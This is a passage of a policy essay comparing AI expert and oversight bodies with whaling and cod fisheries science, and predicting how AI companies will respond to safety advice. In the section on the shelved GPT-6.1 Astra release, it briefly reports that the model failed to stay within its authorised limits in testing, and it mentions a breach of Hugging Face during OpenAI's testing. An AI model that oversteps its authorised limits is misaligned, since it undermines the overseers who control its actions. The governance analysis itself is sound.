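Of the five bodies, the EU's scientific panel has the clearest route from a finding to a binding decision. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI companies. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents and test the model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company if it refuses.

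The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, so the experts do not depend entirely on what companies volunteer. But the Act says only that the Commission "may" respond to an alert, so the experts cannot require an investigation.

The British and American institutes can test some models before release, but only because the companies agree. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, stated that it would not be a regulator. If the institute finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company and the government, but it has no legal power to delay the release.

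The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Brookings. A company that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably refuse to renew its agreement, which may discourage CAISI from reaching harsh conclusions.

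In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role, and does not mention testing. Brookings finds it unclear whether this access will be connected to CAISI's evaluations.

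The American government can still intervene. The Brookings summary refers to a government hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which prompted many countries in an American-led technology partnership to seek assurances of continued access to American models. Since the June order disclaims any power to block a release, the hold presumably rested on other powers or on political pressure. Expert bodies without authority may therefore still matter if officials who have it listen to them.

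### Who decides inside the companies?

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They usually decide for themselves which safeguards to use and when a model is ready, and the largest have written policies for making those decisions.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group of company staff. Under the 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, may accept or reject it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

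Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. They judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and a trust that helps choose the board's members. At both companies, the person who weighs the experts' concerns is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The boards are a check on that person, but they are also part of the company.

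Outsiders can see little of how this works in practice. Experts at the Brookings event complained that they knew little about the companies' internal precautions beyond what is in the published policies and the reports on individual models. Some proposed that companies give evaluators information too sensitive to publish.

### A pledge dropped and a release withheld

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on reports about the remaining risks.

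A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals do not, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But the new condition removes the pledge when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Published risk reports help outsiders criticise a decision but do not oblige the company to change it.

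That September, OpenAI made a more cautious choice and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. So a company can act on its own experts' findings even when no law requires it to and it has already planned the release.

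The tests may not have been the only reason OpenAI shelved the model. In July, OpenAI's testing of unreleased models had led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and another failure would have hurt OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model because it had begun releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September, as AFP reported. OpenAI made the decision itself, so it can also reverse it.

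## What do the whaling and cod cases predict for AI expert bodies?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI expert bodies and the scientists who advised on whaling or northern cod. The closest is Orange Pill Wiki's *The North Atlantic Cod Collapse*, a page on an AI-themed website. It treats the collapse as a lesson in resilience and argues that managers who optimise for one measure can miss a sudden change in the whole system.

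Writers on AI governance usually take their precedents from fields other than fisheries and whaling. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on treaties about trade, ozone and climate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an expert commission modelled on the international panels for climate, biodiversity and ozone, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still treats the climate panel as a blueprint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares AI with nuclear secrecy, genetic engineering and the lie detector.

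The climate and biodiversity panels describe a problem and leave others to set limits. Whaling and fishing bodies had to set catch limits every year, so it is easier to check whether the scientific advice made a difference. But the whaling and cod cases are famous because they went wrong, so predictions based on them will probably be too gloomy. The five predictions below are inferences from these two cases, not findings from research on AI.

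### Warnings without a threshold will change little

In 1954 the Whaling Commission said that "clear signs of depletion" among fin whales would call for a large cut in the catch, but it left each government to decide whether the signs were clear. Governments and companies are likely to treat AI warnings the same way if nobody has agreed in advance how much danger requires action and what that action should be. They could then accept a warning and still decide that it is too early to act.

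Several costly decisions that followed a general warning from an expert body, with no threshold or rule behind them, would refute this prediction.

The UN panel's July 2026 report has so far produced general calls rather than commitments. Companies do have thresholds on paper, and many of the leading ones committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define intolerable levels of risk, as Tech Policy Press notes in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. But a threshold is of little use if the company alone decides whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, called "dramatic acceleration". According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of the testing organisation METR wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic said it would publish its own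 analysis of where it stood.

The best evidence against the prediction came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he gave stronger safeguards as the reason and said no safety incident had caused the delay. No outside body had set a limit. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against the prediction. But both companies acted on their own judgement rather than an expert panel's, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The prediction therefore looks stronger for outside panels than for experts inside the companies.

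### Companies with money at stake will stress uncertainty

A lower catch limit immediately costs a fleet's owners money, so they benefit from every month that doubt delays one. The Dutch whaling company helped pay for the research group whose chairman argued that the evidence was too weak. AI companies have similar reasons to stress doubts about AI's dangers and to support researchers who share those doubts. The prediction that they will do so would be wrong if companies generally accepted unwelcome findings, and if researchers they paid reached much the same conclusions about risk as other researchers.

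In the fin whale dispute, the doubter had industry money. The largest AI companies have mostly behaved in the opposite way so far. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the people with the most to lose from a slowdown are lobbying hardest for regulation. In June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and outside critics doubted this, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

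Lobbying for rules can also serve a company's interests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated licensing system, while a startup would struggle. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually capture a regulator slowly and privately, whereas the public is debating AI openly and is mostly wary of the industry. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese edition of the same article, reports both views.

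The prediction of sponsored dissent is harder to check. Industry pays for much of the research on AI, and Oweke notes that some large technology firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable findings. A company that does this does not need to pay a dissenter, because the unwelcome evidence never appears. Some dissenters also have no sponsor. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It recommends reducing the uncertainty and making society more resilient. Slijper's technical objections were also partly right, so a test of this prediction has to consider both who pays the researchers and what they say.

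### Experts who depend on company data will understate the danger

The cod assessors relied heavily on the trawlers' own catch rates, which stayed high while the stock was in trouble, so the error favoured the fleets without anyone having to lie. An AI evaluator who sees only what a company shares could likewise err in the company's favour. The historical basis for this prediction is thin, however, because the false Soviet whaling returns could push stock estimates in either direction. Independent checks would refute the prediction if they showed that evaluations based on company data exaggerated the danger about as often as they understated it.

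METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 it spent about eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and used internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

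People with less access had expected slower progress. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included. This fits the prediction, since leaving out those models made progress look slower than it was.

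Anthropic's public statements also left out some of its own doubts. In August it reported a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that put the central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was therefore defensible, but it gave readers less reason to worry than the full version.

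METR relied almost entirely on Anthropic's data and still reached a conclusion that alarmed many people. Deep access may matter more than who supplies the data. METR also takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. In 1958, whaling companies also withheld their factory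 ships' catch figures from the scientists on commercial grounds, but they did not make a safety argument.

The errors that favour an AI company are also harder to identify than those that favoured trawler owners, who gained from a high estimate of the stock. A finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast may worry regulators but please investors, and METR published such a finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The prediction is therefore more likely to hold for estimates of danger than for estimates of capability.

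### Limits will loosen when they start to cost money

A limit is easy to accept when it doesn't restrict anyone. The Whaling Commission's 1953 cut to its catch limit did not reduce whaling and passed without dissent, but eight governments objected to a 1955 cut that would have reduced it. AI companies are likewise likely to weaken their safety rules when those rules begin to delay profitable models. If a company kept such a rule for many months while a competitor overtook it, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

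Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits the prediction, because it removed the pledge for the situation in which a pause would cost the most. Its six-week delay in November is evidence against the prediction, but it is not yet clear how much the delay will cost. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of it, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares for the first time and they joined a major stock index. January 2027 will be a better test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress on security by then.

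If Anthropic concludes that it has not crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, outsiders will need to see whether it measured the acceleration differently from METR or changed the definition. Scientists published their reasons when they changed the threshold for Canada's cod in 2023, but redactions would make a similar change at Anthropic much harder to judge.

A company that keeps two sets of rules can also loosen one without changing the other. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, alongside its own safety policy.

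### Advice will prevail under certain conditions

Governments followed scientific advice on whaling and fishing more closely when less money was at stake, when an outside power applied pressure, or when they had agreed on a rule beforehand. Whaling limits approached the scientific advice after most of the fleets had gone. The bluefin limit fell while a trade ban was pending, and US law bars fishery councils from setting catch limits above their scientists' figure. These cases predict that advice from AI expert bodies will be followed more closely under the same conditions. AI companies or governments could refute this prediction by regularly following expensive advice without any of these conditions. It would also look wrong if they broke rules agreed in advance as easily as ordinary promises.

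Most of the evidence on such rules for AI consists of proposals. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes under which developers would stop work when a model failed its safety tests:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, and they all pause if any model fails.
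- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Fisheries experience suggests that the voluntary scheme would be the weakest. In 1959 the Antarctic whaling countries set limits for their own fleets that added up to more than the joint limit. The legal scheme resembles the American fisheries law, which has the best record of the remedies tried in fishing.

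Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives a similar reason for making binding commitments in advance. Preparing for AI accidents helps everyone a little, but a few organisations bear the cost, so they invest too little.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait, at first for about 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability levels. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before moving up a level. They did not specify the government's role or the consequences for breaking the rules. Nobody will know whether a rule of this kind can stay in force until it stops a valuable model.

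OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face breach suggests that the list of conditions is incomplete. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. The money at stake had not fallen, and no rule required a pause. An accident may therefore prompt restraint that advice cannot, if it happens early enough to leave room for a response. The whaling and cod fleets had no comparable shock until the animals were already scarce.

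### Where AI looks harder than fishing

The outlook is worse for AI than it was for whaling and cod because AI has no agreed measure like the sustainable yield, the money involved is growing, and the technology changes faster than governments can make rules.

Fisheries scientists never fully agreed on their measure either. Current Affairs' *'Sustainable Fishing' is a Lie* reports that the biologist Peter Larkin declared the maximum sustainable yield dead after about 25 years of use. But a yield is a number of whales or tonnes of fish, so anyone could compare it with the catch.

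*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A capability threshold sets the abilities at which a model counts as too dangerous. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled. But before a model is released, nobody can count the attacks it will make possible, so someone has to estimate them, and a company that dislikes the estimate can dispute it.

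Altman and Brockman suggested measuring how clever a model is by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts text. If p is the typical probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1/p

A lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity is 16. If another company's model splits the same word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is only 4, although it gave the whole word the same chance (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes it hard to compare their models. Perplexity also does not show whether a model can do anything dangerous. The blue whale unit had a similar defect, since it did not show which species the fleets were wiping out.

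The lack of a measure mainly strengthens the first prediction, because a warning is easier to set aside when nobody can say how far the danger exceeds a limit. Its one small advantage is that experts without a figure are less likely to mislead anyone the way the cod assessors did. The assessors had an exact figure for years, and ministers trusted it although it was far too high.

The whaling industry was shrinking when its catch limits fell. By contrast, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in what UA.News calls the largest initial share sale in history. Advisers on AI therefore cannot expect the financial stakes to fall soon and must rely on outside pressure and on rules agreed in advance.

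Such rules take time. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues note that talks on a new technology tend to be especially hard when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know more than governments. Both are true of AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) also complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. A harvest control rule can last for decades because the fish stay much the same, but a rule written for today's AI models may not fit the ones that exist when it takes effect.

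### Differences that could go either way

AI experts disagree more about the size of the danger than whale scientists did. By 1964 every estimate of the sustainable fin whale catch supported a cut. On AI, some experts expect systems nobody can control, while others think strict limits would themselves do harm. This disagreement gives governments a respectable reason to wait. But Canada's cod scientists agreed on a figure in 1989, and the minister still set a higher limit. A consensus on AI might change less than its advocates hope, so this difference doesn't settle the outlook.

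Most AI panels' mandates allow them only to describe risks, so they never give a figure that a government could openly exceed. Similarly, in the late 1950s the whale scientists asked for a lower catch limit without saying how low, and without success.

But a descriptive panel can have influence if another body uses its findings. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a UN committee, founded in 1955 to study the effects of atomic radiation, that has never set or enforced a standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency and others use its assessments to write their own standards. Velasco and colleagues think this separation has helped keep the committee credible, so they advise scientific panels against prescribing policy. The climate panel's reports likewise formed the scientific basis of the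 Paris Agreement, although Cihon and colleagues say negotiators put few legal obligations in it so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The UN's AI panel is also descriptive, but there is no international regulator to turn its findings into standards.

### Companies that ask for a slower pace

The whaling fleets of the 1950s mostly wanted to keep catching whales, but some heads of AI companies are asking for restraint. This difference improves the outlook somewhat and is the clearest evidence against the second prediction.

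Calls to slow AI development grew stronger during 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown or pause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI replied, in effect, that democratic governments should decide such things, not companies acting alone. In late July, Amodei, Pachocki and senior scientists from Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). It asked only for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause, as The Decoder points out. On 12 September, Amodei went further and urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump opposed the idea, as did Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips the models run on.

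Similar calls have led to rules before. In the mid-1970s, biologists asked their colleagues to halt some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the colleagues largely complied. Federally funded research had official guidelines by 1976, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted stricter rules in 1977. Issues in Science and Technology stresses that the scientists' own restraint was only a small part of this process, and that voluntary halts have rarely been enough. The biologists also had an easier task because most biotechnology companies came later.

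In the 1930s, whaling companies agreed to limit their catch because the price of oil had collapsed. AI companies may also have a financial motive to slow down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit them because each new model costs far more than the last and investors would see a clearer path to profit. If so, their restraint may end when it is no longer profitable.

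AI companies are asking for a law with outside inspectors, while the whaling companies made private deals. The AI companies may have little choice, so their request may be weak evidence of sincerity. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American competition law might forbid rival laboratories to agree on a pause, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A company that wanted a slowdown only for the money would therefore also have to ask the government for help.

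The companies' conduct does not establish their motives either. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that METR was measuring Anthropic's doubled rate of progress while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. He may still have been sincere, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, just as a whaling company that bought no new boats lost whales to those that did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) said in its headline that carrying out the agreement would be harder. In an early example of this difficulty, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but according to thezvi they have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

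The companies' behavior when a limit hurts them will be better evidence than their current statements. The whaling agreements of the 1930s broke down after one party left and rivals from other countries joined the hunt. A federal law could stop an American company from pulling out of an agreement, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei says he rejects a full pause partly because of the risk that authoritarian states would get ahead.
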